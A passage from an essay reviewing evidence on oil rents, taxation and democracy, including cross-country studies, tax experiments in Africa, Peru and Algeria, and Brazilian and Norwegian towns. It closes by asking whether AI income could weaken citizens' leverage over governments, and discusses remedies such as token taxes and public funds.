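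Tax bargaining depends on what the treasury collects, which fuel exports and oil production don't measure. In 2001 Ross tested the link between taxation and democracy in 104 countries, using the share of government revenue from taxes on income, profits, capital gains, goods and services. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the democracy score was about 0.2 points higher. Including taxes in the regression also reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so lower taxation could explain part of oil's harm to democracy.

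The relationship disappeared when Ross used tax data from two or three years earlier instead of one, so he concluded that people respond to a tax increase quickly or not at all. His measure did not separate taxes on wages from taxes on business, and taxes on profits can include payments by oil companies. The result therefore somewhat supports the claim that governments need tax revenue, but does not show that they need revenue from taxing work.

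In 2004 he found that democracy rose with taxes relative to public services, but not with taxes alone. That finding complicates this result, because a government's tax share does not measure the services it provides.

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, argue that most researchers had studied resource income because revenue data were poor, even though the theory was about the composition of government revenue. They repeated leading earlier tests with a new dataset from the International Centre for Tax and Development, which aims to separate resource revenue from other taxes, and found support for a political resource curse.

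Prichard and colleagues report in their 2018 journal version that the effect is large and comes from changes in government revenue, not resource income. Of the statistical studies discussed here, theirs comes closest to testing the argument about taxes.

Oil's share of government revenue can rise because tax collection falls, even if oil revenue is unchanged. A government that receives $90 per person from oil and $30 from taxes gets 75% of its revenue from oil. If its tax offices collapse and collect only $10, the share rises to 90%. Accountable governments may also choose to keep taxing, as Norway's did, so a correlation between taxes and democracy does not show that taxes made governments accountable.

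UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, now maintains the revenue dataset and still adds years and countries. But the data begin in 1980, about when Andersen and Ross find that the harmful effect began, so researchers cannot use them to test whether government revenue had the same effect earlier.

### Testing the size and inequality of the non-resource economy

Researchers can test whether the non-resource economy changes the effect of oil by adding an interaction term, which multiplies the two. Let *R* be rents per person and *N* non-resource income per person, both in thousands of dollars. A simplified equation for the democracy score is

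score = *a* + *bR* + *cN* + *d*(*R* × *N*)

An extra $1,000 of rent per person then changes the score by *b* + *dN*. If *b* is −3 and *d* is 0.2, the extra rent lowers the score by 2 points where non-resource income is $5,000 and has no effect where it is $15,000. If *d* were zero, the effect of rent would not depend on the size of the non-resource economy.

Neither Ross in 2001 nor Andersen and Ross in their main models included an interaction between oil and income per person, so they did not test whether oil does less damage in richer countries. Both studies controlled for income per person, but that shows only whether richer countries are more democratic.

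Dunning's cross-country tests in *Crude Democracy* examined whether the effect of oil depended on inequality in the private economy. He measured inequality by the share of industrial income that went to owners instead of workers, and multiplied it by oil rents per person. Oil's harmful effect weakened as inequality rose, and the effect could become positive in very unequal countries. Haber and Menaldo describe this as a conditionally positive effect.

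This supports Dunning's idea that rents can reassure the rich, and fits less well with the view that broad taxation protects democracy. But Dunning's theory also requires a private economy large enough for the rich to fear taxes on it. A full test would measure how the effect of rents varies with both inequality and the size of that economy, and there are few high-rent countries for each combination of the two. Many oil states also lack good data on inequality.

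Herb argued in 2017 that regressions are poorly suited to such questions, because rents may help democracy in one country and harm it in another for different reasons, and each added condition leaves fewer countries to compare. He cites a 2014 study by Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave, which examined seven countries that became reliant on oil after the 1973 price shock and also argued that the effects of rents depend on several conditions at once. Herb prefers careful case studies, although it is still difficult to separate one cause from another in them.

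### Few democracies at the high end

Ross's tables, based mostly on 1995 figures, show how little evidence there is about democracies that depend heavily on oil. Thirteen countries had fuel exports above 20% of GDP, from Algeria at 21% to Brunei at 48%, and none was an established democracy. Venezuela came next at 19%, and Norway had 13%. Two of the three usual examples ranked high in nonfuel minerals, with Botswana first at 35% and Chile fourth at 13%. Zambia, which had voted out its longtime president in 1991, ranked second at 25%.

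Measuring oil income per person leaves few democracies to compare. Andersen and Ross list eleven countries that earned at least $500 per person from oil in 1970 and remained significant producers. Of these, only Venezuela and Trinidad and Tobago were democracies for most of the following decades, and Venezuela's democracy later collapsed.

The strongest candidates for a precedent are almost absent from these studies. Polity rates only countries with at least half a million people, so it leaves out Nauru, Kiribati and Tuvalu. Ross's data end five years before Timor-Leste became independent, and Haber and Menaldo's data cover only its first few years. Iraq is a more recent borderline case. Oil has supplied around nine tenths of its government revenue, and the country has held competitive elections since 2005, but armed groups have great influence and Freedom House rates it not free.

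Estimates for the highest levels of dependence therefore come mostly from dictatorships, many of them on the Arabian Peninsula. In their 2021 review, Smith and Waldner argue that oil also affected which places became countries. Britain had reason to protect small oil-rich monarchies that larger neighbors might otherwise have absorbed, and each is now counted in the data as a separate undemocratic oil state. If they are right, part of the correlation exists because oil helped small monarchies survive as independent states, not because it changed their governments.

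Newer data can improve the measurement of accountability. Varieties of Democracy, a research project based in Sweden, gives separate ratings to elections, checks by parliaments and courts, and pressure from citizens and the media. These ratings could show which of the three weakens as rents rise, but the project also leaves out Nauru, Kiribati and Tuvalu.

Ross's estimate implies that an economy living almost wholly on rents, with fuel exports at 90% of GDP, would lose about 3.1 points out of 10. That assumes a rise from 80% to 90% does the same harm as a rise from 10% to 20%. But the highest figure in his table is 48%, so his data cannot show whether, beyond that level, losing the last taxpayers would do far more damage than losing the first few, or hardly any damage.

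## Experiments on whether people watch tax money more closely

Experiments avoid the main weakness of comparisons between countries because researchers randomly choose who pays a tax or hears about one. If those people then behave differently from the others, the tax is the likely cause.

Most of these experiments test Moore's suggestion that people feel more entitled to complain about money they paid in tax. They provide less evidence about bargaining, which depends on how rulers respond.

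### Does paying a tax make people less tolerant of waste?

Laura Paler (2013) ran one of the first field experiments on this question, in a poor district of Indonesia. She drew some people's attention to the taxes in the local budget and others' to its windfalls, and separately gave some people in each group information about the government. *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results but gives only the direction of the effects. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget but no more willing to take part in politics. It was also more willing to punish the incumbent, but only among people who had not received the information. People in the windfall group who had received the information were just as intolerant of misuse as the tax group.

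Information may therefore have some of the same effects as taxation. Paler also found no sign that people felt more powerful when the government seemed to depend more on their taxes, although tax bargaining theory predicts that they would. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists a 2022 reanalysis of Paler's data that reproduced seven of eight claims.

Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, tested one possible reason people watch tax money more closely: loss aversion, the tendency of most people to mind losing $10 more than missing a chance to gain $10. In Martin's games in Uganda, a "Leader" divided a group fund, and a "Citizen" could pay to punish the Leader for keeping too much. The fund was either free money or a tax on the Citizen's own earnings.

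A simplified version of Martin's model shows how the tax could change the Citizen's decision. Suppose the Citizen starts with 10, the fund holds 4, and a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

- **Free money:** The Leader passes on 2 of the 4. The Citizen has 12 instead of a possible 14 and feels a missed gain of 2.
- **Taxed money:** The Citizen pays 4 into the fund and gets 2 back. The Citizen has 8 instead of the original 10, and this loss of 2 feels like 4.

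If punishing the Leader is worthwhile only when the grievance exceeds 3, the Citizen punishes in the second case but not in the first. To avoid punishment, the Leader would have to return at least 2.5 when the money is taxed, but only 1 when it is free.

In the games, taxation increased Citizens' willingness to punish by about 12%, and by 30% among those with the most experience of paying taxes. In a separate survey experiment, taxation also made politically active Ugandans more willing to punish corruption.

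Martin compares two events in Uganda in 2012. Almost $20 million of foreign aid vanished from the prime minister's office, and the public response was muted. In the town of Lira, market vendors who paid fees to the city dumped rotting garbage outside City Hall because the city had stopped collecting their trash. Collection quickly resumed. But the uncollected garbage was also driving away the vendors' customers, so they might have protested even if they had paid no fees.

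An online experiment by Ingrid Hoem Sjursen suggests that the details of taxation matter. Alvarado and colleagues report that taxes made people more willing to punish a leader only if they had both earned the money and held it before paying. Workers whose employers deduct the tax never hold that money, so taxes on labor might provoke less scrutiny than their size would imply.

### Why people may feel they own oil money too

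Larger experiments in Ghana and Uganda found no special reaction to taxes. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2017), in *Taxation without representation*, asked people to sign petitions and donate money to get government spending scrutinized. They varied whether the money at issue came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. Roughly half of the participants signed and donated, whatever the source. Even people who paid taxes were no more willing to act over tax money, and they did not think officials were less likely to misuse it.

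*Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2019) reports the study with nationally representative samples and suggests two explanations for the result. One is that many Ghanaians and Ugandans pay mainly value-added tax, which is hidden in prices. The other is that people feel they own all public money, including money from oil and aid.

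*Do Indirect Taxes Bite* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) develops the first explanation, arguing that hidden taxes may put much less pressure on governments than direct ones. Ghana's 1995 riots over value-added tax do not disprove this, because shopkeepers could always see the tax.

The second explanation can also account for the difference between these results and those of Martin's games. Players in a laboratory have no prior claim to the free money, but citizens may see their country's oil as an inheritance. Under Ghana's constitution, the president holds the country's minerals in trust for the people. In the example above, a Citizen who already counts the fund as their own starts from 14 instead of 10. If the Leader passes on only 2, the Citizen feels the same loss as someone who paid the tax.

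In *Owning It* (2020), De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues tried to change people's sense of ownership directly. In laboratory games in Ghana and Uganda, people who felt more ownership of the money were more willing to punish leaders for how they spent it. A national survey experiment in Uganda had weaker results. According to Alvarado and colleagues, it increased people's sense of ownership but did not significantly change their behavior, except among those who felt they had little political influence.

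Alvarado and colleagues ran an experiment in rural Peru with 1,950 people in districts that receive a share of mining fees. They told some people that the local budget came from taxes and others that a budget of the same size came from mining. People felt more ownership of the tax money than of the mining money. The researchers could strengthen that feeling slightly for tax money, but only among people who said they paid at least two kinds of tax. They could not strengthen it for mining money.

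People who felt more ownership of tax money said they were more likely to monitor their local government, but they were no more likely to do anything that took effort. Among people who sent comments to their mayor, those in the tax group were more likely to ask for favors for themselves or their own group. A taxpayer who wants something back may ask for a job for a cousin rather than a published budget, which would not make the government more accountable to anyone else.

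The Peruvian results cast doubt on whether a government or campaign group could easily persuade people that mining money is theirs. Norwegians and Timorese may have reached that view over years of public argument about their funds, which a single interview cannot reproduce.

### A real tax in Kananga

The experiments above mostly imitated taxation or reminded people of it. In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï Central, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began collecting an actual property tax in the city of Kananga. It randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighborhoods its collectors would visit. Weigel studied the results in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020).

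In the chosen neighborhoods, collectors went door to door, registered owners, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house and asked for payment. Elsewhere, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

According to a World Bank blog post, national elections had been postponed indefinitely, so Weigel worked with the provincial government to create other ways for citizens to take part. People could attend public meetings with officials or leave anonymous evaluations of the government in a box downtown. On average, those who took part gave up about a day's household income in travel costs and lost time.

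Taxation increased participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 16% to 21%. The effect persisted about eight months after the collectors' visits. Many people at the meetings wanted better services before they would pay. One said that erosion was threatening the neighborhood while the government did nothing, and asked why anyone should pay.

People who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people in the same neighborhoods who did not. Participation was instead associated with being registered as a taxpayer. This counts against loss aversion as the explanation, because people who had not paid had not lost any money. It fits bargaining better, since a registered owner who has not yet paid can still withhold the tax. But some people took part after paying, when they had given up that leverage for the year.

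The visits may also have shown people that the government had more money and ability than they had thought. Residents of taxed neighborhoods came to believe that it collected more revenue, wasted less and had more responsibility for public services. If that is why they took part, a state funded by oil might produce the same reaction by publishing its income. Repeated visits should have been a stronger sign of the government's ability, but people who received several were no more active than those who received one. Weigel considers bargaining the better explanation but does not rule this one out.

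The property tax brought in just under 5% of the province's revenue, and people made demands even though the government barely depended on the tax they could withhold. Weigel measured those demands but not whether officials met them.

### Telling Algerians what oil saved them

In February 2019 Algerians began weekly protests, known as the Hirak, against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's plan to seek a fifth term. He resigned in early April, but the protesters kept demanding a change of the whole political system. In *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, Kubinec and Milner (2024) used the protests to test whether learning about oil-funded benefits makes people less willing to challenge a dictatorship.

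From April to July they recruited 9,721 people through Facebook advertisements and randomly divided them into groups.

| Group | People | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 2,439 | Nothing |
| Fuel | 3,919 | What their gasoline or taxi rides would cost in Tunisia |
| Value-added tax | 2,366 | How much of this tax they would pay in Tunisia |
| Oil revenue | 997 | Oil's share of Algerian state revenue had risen from 34% to 40% |

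Tunisia was a useful comparison because it is Algeria's neighbor, had little oil and was then a democracy. People in the fuel and tax groups first reported what they spent, and the survey used their answers to calculate a personal figure. Someone who had spent 5,000 dinars on gasoline would read that it would have cost 10,000 in Tunisia. Taxi rides cost about 17% more there. Algerians paid about 3 dinars of value-added tax for every 100 dinars of shopping, while Tunisians paid about 7. The messages described Tunisia as a democracy, and half of them added that its elections were free and fair, but the addition made no noticeable difference.

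People then rated the government on jobs, health and education, corruption, reform and stability. All three messages improved the ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, the messages did not change people's willingness to protest or move money abroad, but people became slightly more willing to complain to an official about services.

These averages count against a simple version of rentier theory, in which people who get a good deal, such as cheap gasoline, stop asking for a say in government. Algerians who learned they were getting a better deal than Tunisians thought somewhat better of their government but were just as likely to say they would protest.

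After reading the fuel or tax message, the wealthiest people also became less willing to protest, by nearly 2 points, while the poorest became more willing, so the two reactions largely canceled out in the averages. The message improved opinion of the government among the wealthy but not among the poor, who may have seen it as a reminder that others were getting most of the benefits.

Other answers in the survey support this interpretation. Wealthier people were more likely to say that the movement should bring democracy and end corruption, while poorer people wanted jobs and higher wages. Kubinec and Milner suggest that the wealthy had not thought about what a new system might cost them until they saw the Tunisian prices. This resembles Dunning's view that the rich judge democracy partly by how much it will tax them, although in Algeria the oil money was making dictatorship more attractive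 to them.

The split between rich and poor is less certain than the averages, because Kubinec and Milner had not planned that comparison before they collected the data. They had also reported the split in a 2022 draft, based on 5,968 people, but that draft used the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation. The participants were younger than Algerians in general and had responded to an advertisement about the protests. Kubinec and Milner adjusted the results for age, sex and district, but could not adjust for interest in politics.

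The comparison with Tunisia also combined two changes, a democratic government and the loss of oil. Algeria would still have its oil if it became a democracy, and a new government could keep gasoline cheap. People who noticed this had no reason to give up on the protests. A comparison with an elected government that had oil would have better tested whether people would trade representation for benefits.

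### Towns in Brazil and Norway

Local governments offer evidence about politicians as well as citizens. Towns in the same country share courts, parties and election rules, and some receive more outside money than others for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Researchers can use these differences in funding as natural experiments.

In Brazil, federal transfers to a town jump when its population passes certain thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets more money than a similar town just below it. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues used these jumps in a 2013 study and found that larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated challengers for mayor, yet made incumbents more likely to win reelection.

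Brazilian oil royalties had similar effects. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that towns with offshore oil reported spending much more on public services, but the services improved far less than they should have for the extra money. Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz found that royalties paid for many more public jobs and at first gave mayors a large advantage in elections. The advantage later disappeared, which suggests that voters eventually noticed how little they were getting. A survey taken soon after a windfall would not detect that change.

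Lucie Gadenne compared these windfalls with local taxes, using a program that helped Brazilian towns improve their tax collection. In Kubinec and Milner's summary of her results, towns invested extra tax revenue in public goods such as education but used extra grants for discretionary projects. According to Alvarado and colleagues, studies elsewhere in Latin America also find that taxes improve public services while windfalls increase corruption and patronage.

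Taxpayers' vigilance is only one possible reason for the difference. Towns had to apply for Gadenne's program, so their mayors may have been more interested in good administration than other mayors. Revenue from a better tax register also tends to last, while royalties fall with the oil price. A careful mayor might therefore build a school with the tax revenue but avoid hiring teachers with royalties, even if voters watched both equally closely.

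The effect of the amount of money can also be confused with the effect of its source. Suppose one town has 100 in taxes, another has 100 in taxes and 50 from a power plant, and a third has 150 in taxes. If the second town wastes more than the first, that may be because it is richer. Only a comparison with the third town, which has the same total, shows whether the source matters.

Lars-Erik Borge, Pernille Parmer and Ragnar Torvik made this kind of comparison across Norwegian municipalities in *Local Natural Resource Curse?* (2015). Some municipalities earn large sums from hydropower because they have steep rivers and plenty of rain. The researchers used this geography to predict each municipality's hydropower income, because it should not affect how well a council works except through that income. They measured efficiency by the amount of services a municipality provided for its money.

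Richer Norwegian municipalities were less efficient, but hydropower revenue reduced efficiency no more than other revenue did. This is evidence against the idea that Norwegians watch taxes more closely than resource income. The finding fits the OECD's complaint about wasteful transport projects, which could result from having so much money, whatever its source.

However, local taxes in Norway are a weak example of bargaining. Parliament sets the maximum rate of local income tax, and nearly all municipalities charged that maximum, so residents had little opportunity to bargain over tax rates and services. The Norwegian and Brazilian results may also differ because Norwegian towns have stronger officials and less corruption, which limit the harm a windfall can do.

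### Rulers who still needed taxpayers

Most of the experiments were short and involved little money, whereas tax bargaining can take years. Prichard (2015) studied it in Ghana, Kenya and Ethiopia and found that taxation made governments more responsive by giving taxpayers more political power, but the process varied greatly and was often slow. People who are reminded of their taxes during an interview don't have time to form an association, withhold payment or negotiate with a minister.

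None of the experiments took place under a government that could do without taxpayers altogether. Kubinec and Milner showed Algerians figures in which the state still got 60 of every 100 dinars from taxes. Brazilian and Norwegian towns that received windfalls still had to obey national courts and auditors, which were partly funded by taxes from the rest of the country. Even a mayor with enough royalties to ignore local taxpayers could not close the courts or cancel an election.

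The experiments also changed what citizens paid or knew, but not how much rulers needed their taxes. The results from Ghana and Uganda suggest that people there cared equally about oil money and tax money. Even if that were true everywhere, a ruler who did not need citizens' taxes could more easily refuse their demands, as Kuwait's emir did until Iraq invaded.

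## What changes if AI becomes the source of rent

Oil states need few taxpayers, but they still need workers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do most jobs more cheaply than people, a government might live on taxes from a few AI companies and need hardly anyone's labor. Some writers call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. They argue that governments build schools and maintain fair courts partly because productive people pay taxes, and that companies treat employees well partly because good ones are hard to find. If the money came from AI instead, governments and companies would lose these reasons, and people who could not sell their labor would have little to bargain with.

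*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. People steer governments and economies deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Governments and economies also depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, which limits how badly they can neglect those people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and they think AI could remove it gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Each government would automate for fear of its rivals doing so first. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to write and apply laws, and protests would lose their force.

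Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as an existing example and write that people participate less in politics when they pay no tax. The evidence for this is mixed. The property tax in Kananga brought more people to public meetings, but Ghanaians and Ugandans were as willing to act over oil money as over taxes. Kuwait better supports the other half of the argument, that rulers who need no taxes can refuse citizens' demands.

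The argument does not depend on people becoming poor. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent heavily on schools, health care and public jobs, and *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is wrong to list those two countries with Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. Kuwait's citizens, the nearest human comparison to people in an automated economy, were living comfortably when they lost their parliament.

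### Did Norway escape through good government alone?

Anyone who makes this argument has to explain Norway. A common explanation is that Norway escaped the resource curse purely because it had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), an economics paper on wages and automation, also treats Norway as an exception among mineral-rich countries and mentions only its democracy and its oil fund.

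Norway had both good institutions and a diversified economy, and mainland taxes still pay for more than two thirds of the central government's budget. People who warn of an intelligence curse usually list institutions and diversification as separate ways to escape it, and credit Norway only with good institutions, leaving out its taxpayers.

The omission matters because the two explanations lead to different advice. If good government was enough, a democracy could live safely on AI income once it had strengthened its courts and set up a well-run fund. If the need for taxes also mattered, those preparations might fail once wages had shrunk. Norway's parliament could save the oil money and keep taxing work because most Norwegians had jobs, but a parliament in an automated economy would not have that option.

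### How much rich democracies rely on taxing work

Most rich democracies are still very far from depending on rents. The table uses 2023 figures from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) and leaves out some minor taxes.

| Share of tax revenue, % | Personal income tax and social contributions | Corporate tax | VAT and other taxes on consumption | Property taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
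| OECD average | 49 | 12 | 31 | 5 |
| United States | 64 | 9 | 17 | 11 |
| Norway | 45 | 29 | 23 | 3 |
| Ireland | 47 | 22 | 26 | 5 |
| Chile | 15 | 25 | 54 | 7 |

The first column slightly overstates taxes on work, because personal income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. Norway's corporate share includes the taxes on oil companies. Chile shows that a democracy can raise little from taxes on wages, although Chileans still pay most of their consumption taxes out of their earnings.

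Governments have recently come to rely more on taxing labor. Taxes in OECD countries averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest on record. Personal income tax grew relative to GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data, and the OECD (2025) reports that governments raised effective tax rates on labor to meet spending pressures. Over a longer period, corporate tax has also grown, from 12.3% of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023 across 135 countries and territories, many of them poorer than OECD members, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

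Labor's share of income is falling in the United States, though how far depends on the measure. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that it had stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 in the nonfarm business sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further drop. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' pay at 49.6% of gross domestic income, the sum of all income from production, in the third quarter. That figure excludes what the self-employed earn.

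AI probably caused little of the decline in workers' share of US income, because most of it came before companies used AI widely. The economist Gregory Daco says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that recent US productivity gains also predate AI.

Labor's share of income can fall without wages falling. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in 12 industrialized economies labor's share is above the level that would maximize wages, so some kinds of automation could lower the share and raise wages. That result assumes competitive markets. Even where it holds, workers could become richer and still lose political leverage. If a country's wages double while its other income grows tenfold, workers pay twice as much tax, but the government depends on them less.

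### What happens to taxes if labor's share falls to 10%

Suppose labor's share of income in an average OECD country fell from 60% to 10% and tax rates did not change. In 2023, personal income taxes, social contributions and payroll taxes came to 17.5% of GDP. If they all fell on labor income, and labor income was 60% of GDP, it was taxed at about 29%. Corporate tax came to 3.8% of GDP, or 9.5% of the 40% that did not go to labor.

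The result depends on consumer spending. In the second column of figures below, spending stays the same relative to GDP because owners spend what workers used to. In the third, it halves because owners save or invest most of their extra income.

| Revenue, % of GDP (share of total) | Labor's share 60% | Labor's share 10%, same spending | Labor's share 10%, spending halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labor | 17.5 (52%) | 2.9 (12%) | 2.9 (16%) |
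| Corporate tax | 3.8 (11%) | 8.6 (36%) | 8.6 (46%) |
| Taxes on consumption | 10.4 (31%) | 10.4 (44%) | 5.2 (28%) |
| Property and other taxes | 2.0 (6%) | 2.0 (8%) | 2.0 (11%) |
| Total | 33.7 | 23.9 | 18.7 |

The state's revenue would fall by between 29% and 45% relative to GDP. It could still collect as much as before if the economy grew by 41% in the milder case or 80% in the harsher one, but it would probably have to support far more people without wages.

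Neither case produces a near-total rent state, since corporate tax supplies less than half of revenue in both. The state would come close to being one if it taxed profits enough to make up the lost revenue. In the harsher case, restoring revenue to 33.7% of GDP would mean raising 23.6% of GDP from profits, at a rate of about 26% instead of 9.5%. Profits would then supply 70% of revenue. Some consumption taxes would also fall on money that people had received from AI companies or the government. Counting half of those taxes as AI income would raise the share to 78%, above the three-quarters threshold.

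Not all of those profits would be rent, because owners also need a normal return on their computers and factories. But citizens' leverage depends less on this distinction than on whether the government can raise the money without their cooperation.

### Ireland and its largest taxpayers

Ireland already depends on about ten large companies, mostly American technology and drug firms, for more than a tenth of its tax revenue. They pay more than half of its corporate tax, which supplied 21.5% of all Irish tax revenue in 2023. Large multinationals also pay much of the corporate tax in other countries, averaging 47.1% in 2022, according to a summary of OECD data by Regfollower, a tax news site.

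This reliance seems to have influenced Irish policy. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. Ireland joined Apple in challenging the order, partly to protect its reputation with investors, and lost in 2024. In 2021 it also held out for several months against a 15% global minimum corporate tax before agreeing to it.

A government that relies on a few companies for revenue still has to bargain for it, but with companies that could move their profits elsewhere. Bates and Lien's model predicts such bargaining with taxpayers whose wealth is mobile. The arrangement also resembles Russia's reliance on a few large enterprises after communism. Ireland remains a competitive democracy with free courts and newspapers, but personal income taxes and social contributions supply almost half its tax revenue, so its experience doesn't show what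 would happen if a few companies paid for nearly everything.

### Why a government might find AI harder to live on than oil

An oil state usually owns the oil and can set the terms on which companies extract it. AI profits go to private companies, so a government has to tax them to get a share. Norway can take 78% of oil profits because companies cannot move the oil fields to another country. An AI company can run its models in foreign data centers or assign its patents to a subsidiary in a tax haven. A government that came to rely less on taxing workers and more on taxing AI companies might therefore become more dependent on the companies' owners.

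Competition might also reduce the rent, because rivals can build another AI model, whereas oil companies cannot create another Saudi oil field. The price of using a model has already fallen very fast, and if competition continued, users would receive much of the benefit through lower prices. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects competition to weaken if advanced systems keep requiring huge investments and secret knowledge. A few companies in the United States and China could then control much of the world's supply of cognitive work. Carvalho therefore considers competition policy a critical tool. Such a policy would leave governments with less AI rent to fund themselves, but it would not restore the value of human work.

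Most countries would not own the leading AI companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain that pays license fees to foreign owners. In the model, the rent equals about an eighth of output, close to Norway's highest figure for resource rents since 1970. Because the money leaves the country, ordinary corporate taxes and taxes on robots mostly miss it. Foreign owners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. If companies gained more power over prices, the rent could approach half of output, similar to Timor-Leste's dependence on resources in 2019. Wossnig presents these numbers as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

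Oil producers faced a similar problem when foreign companies ran their oil fields, but they could solve it by nationalizing the fields. As Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, foreign oil companies had to make agreements with governments to reach oil in a particular place, whereas AI companies offer governments a product that they could in principle build anywhere. A country that imports AI has customers and data to bargain with, but it has nothing like an oil field to seize.

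Such a country would lose taxes on wages without gaining the rent, so it would not become a rentier state. Its government would need every remaining taxpayer. Citizens might pay more and receive less, which, according to Ross's findings, should make them more demanding of a government that had little to give. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a related danger, an "absent Leviathan", in which companies and other private groups with powerful AI become too strong for the state to govern.

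### Why AI could leave citizens with less leverage than oil does

Income from oil and diamonds falls when deposits run out or prices drop. Botswana's voters removed their government after diamond revenue had shrunk, and Timor-Leste may have to tax its people more when its petroleum fund is gone. AI does not run out, so citizens could not count on the income from it ending. That income would still not be fully secure, because chips wear out within years and a rival's better model could quickly take a company's customers.

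Replacing soldiers and police with AI would be a more serious change. A government can use oil money to pay an army, but its soldiers may still disobey. When part of Trinidad and Tobago's army mutinied in 1970, the government survived because the coast guard stayed loyal. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that human forces limit a ruler. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that badly mistreats people risks losing the forces' support, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance could weaken both limits, and AI might help a government stop protests before they grow.

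Civil servants also have some power to refuse orders. Tax inspectors, judges and police officers decide how to apply general rules to particular people, and they can delay or question what they are told to do. Bullock and colleagues warn that automating these decisions, together with surveillance, could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to escape society's control. But AI might also enforce legal limits more consistently than a frightened official would, if courts and parliaments controlled its instructions. Bullock and colleagues therefore recommend strong human oversight, privacy protections and new ways for citizens to take part.

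Carvalho thinks elites would have little reason to keep public education or support a basic income once neither production nor military power depended on the population. He presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. In his account, governments built welfare states partly to prevent revolution, and a government with automated forces would have less reason to fear one.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) suggests this view may be too fatalistic. It notes that almost every rich country makes large payments to retired and disabled people whose labor is worth little in the market. Wealthy people also keep paying taxes, because a legal system they all fund would punish anyone who stopped. A similar arrangement might continue indefinitely after AI replaced most work.

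Pensions show that people can keep political influence after they leave work, so long as elections still decide who governs. They are weaker evidence that payments would continue if no voters had any labor to withhold, a situation nobody has seen. Retired people now vote in countries where workers still fund the state and expect to retire one day. Many pensioners also paid contributions for decades and feel they have earned the money.

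### Token taxes

Several proposed remedies would share AI's profits more widely, but not all would give citizens leverage, meaning something that a government or company needs and that citizens could withhold.

A token tax is a charge on AI use. AI companies divide text into small units called tokens and often bill customers by the number of tokens used. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage to the bill. At a 10% rate, someone who buys $100 worth of AI would pay another $10. The country where the customer is would receive the money, even if the model ran abroad.

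Data center owners would check how many tokens an AI company had sold. If they could not verify the number, the tax office would estimate it from typical use of that kind of model. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from Norway, which taxes oil at an official price so companies cannot reduce their tax by reporting a lower one. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's own records.

Politicians and business figures in the United States have proposed several taxes on AI tokens, the units of text that models process. Wossnig summarizes objections by the commentator Dave Friedman. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could change the count to reduce their tax. A domestic tax might also push customers toward foreign models. Prices have fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed tax of 10 cents on a dollar's worth of tokens would be 20 times the price of those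 tokens a year later. A percentage tax would stay proportional to the price, but its revenue would fall with the price unless people used much more AI.

The tax's design determines whether it would reach profits held abroad. Wossnig finds that token taxes largely miss them and that a country importing AI needs to tax foreign companies' local sales or the license fees it pays them. Irwin and colleagues' version is a tax on local sales, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Either tax could provoke retaliation. The United States has threatened tariffs on countries that taxed its technology companies' local sales.

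A larger gap in the proposal is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax on the AI. The government would lose the clerks' income tax and could recover it only through other taxes, such as one on the bank's profits.

Token taxes would raise revenue but give citizens very little leverage over the government. A government would collect them from a few companies, much as Chile once collected nitrate duties at a few ports, and most people would notice them only as slightly higher prices. Customers could stop using AI in protest, but that would be difficult if they needed it for banking or medical care. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. That might secure the revenue, but it would not prevent a later government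 from spending it on something other than its citizens.

### Public funds and shares for everyone

Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produces their income. A basic income, in which the government sends everyone cash, gives the least control because citizens can only vote for the politicians who tax the companies and set the payments. A public fund gives somewhat more, because the state can also vote as a shareholder and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad.

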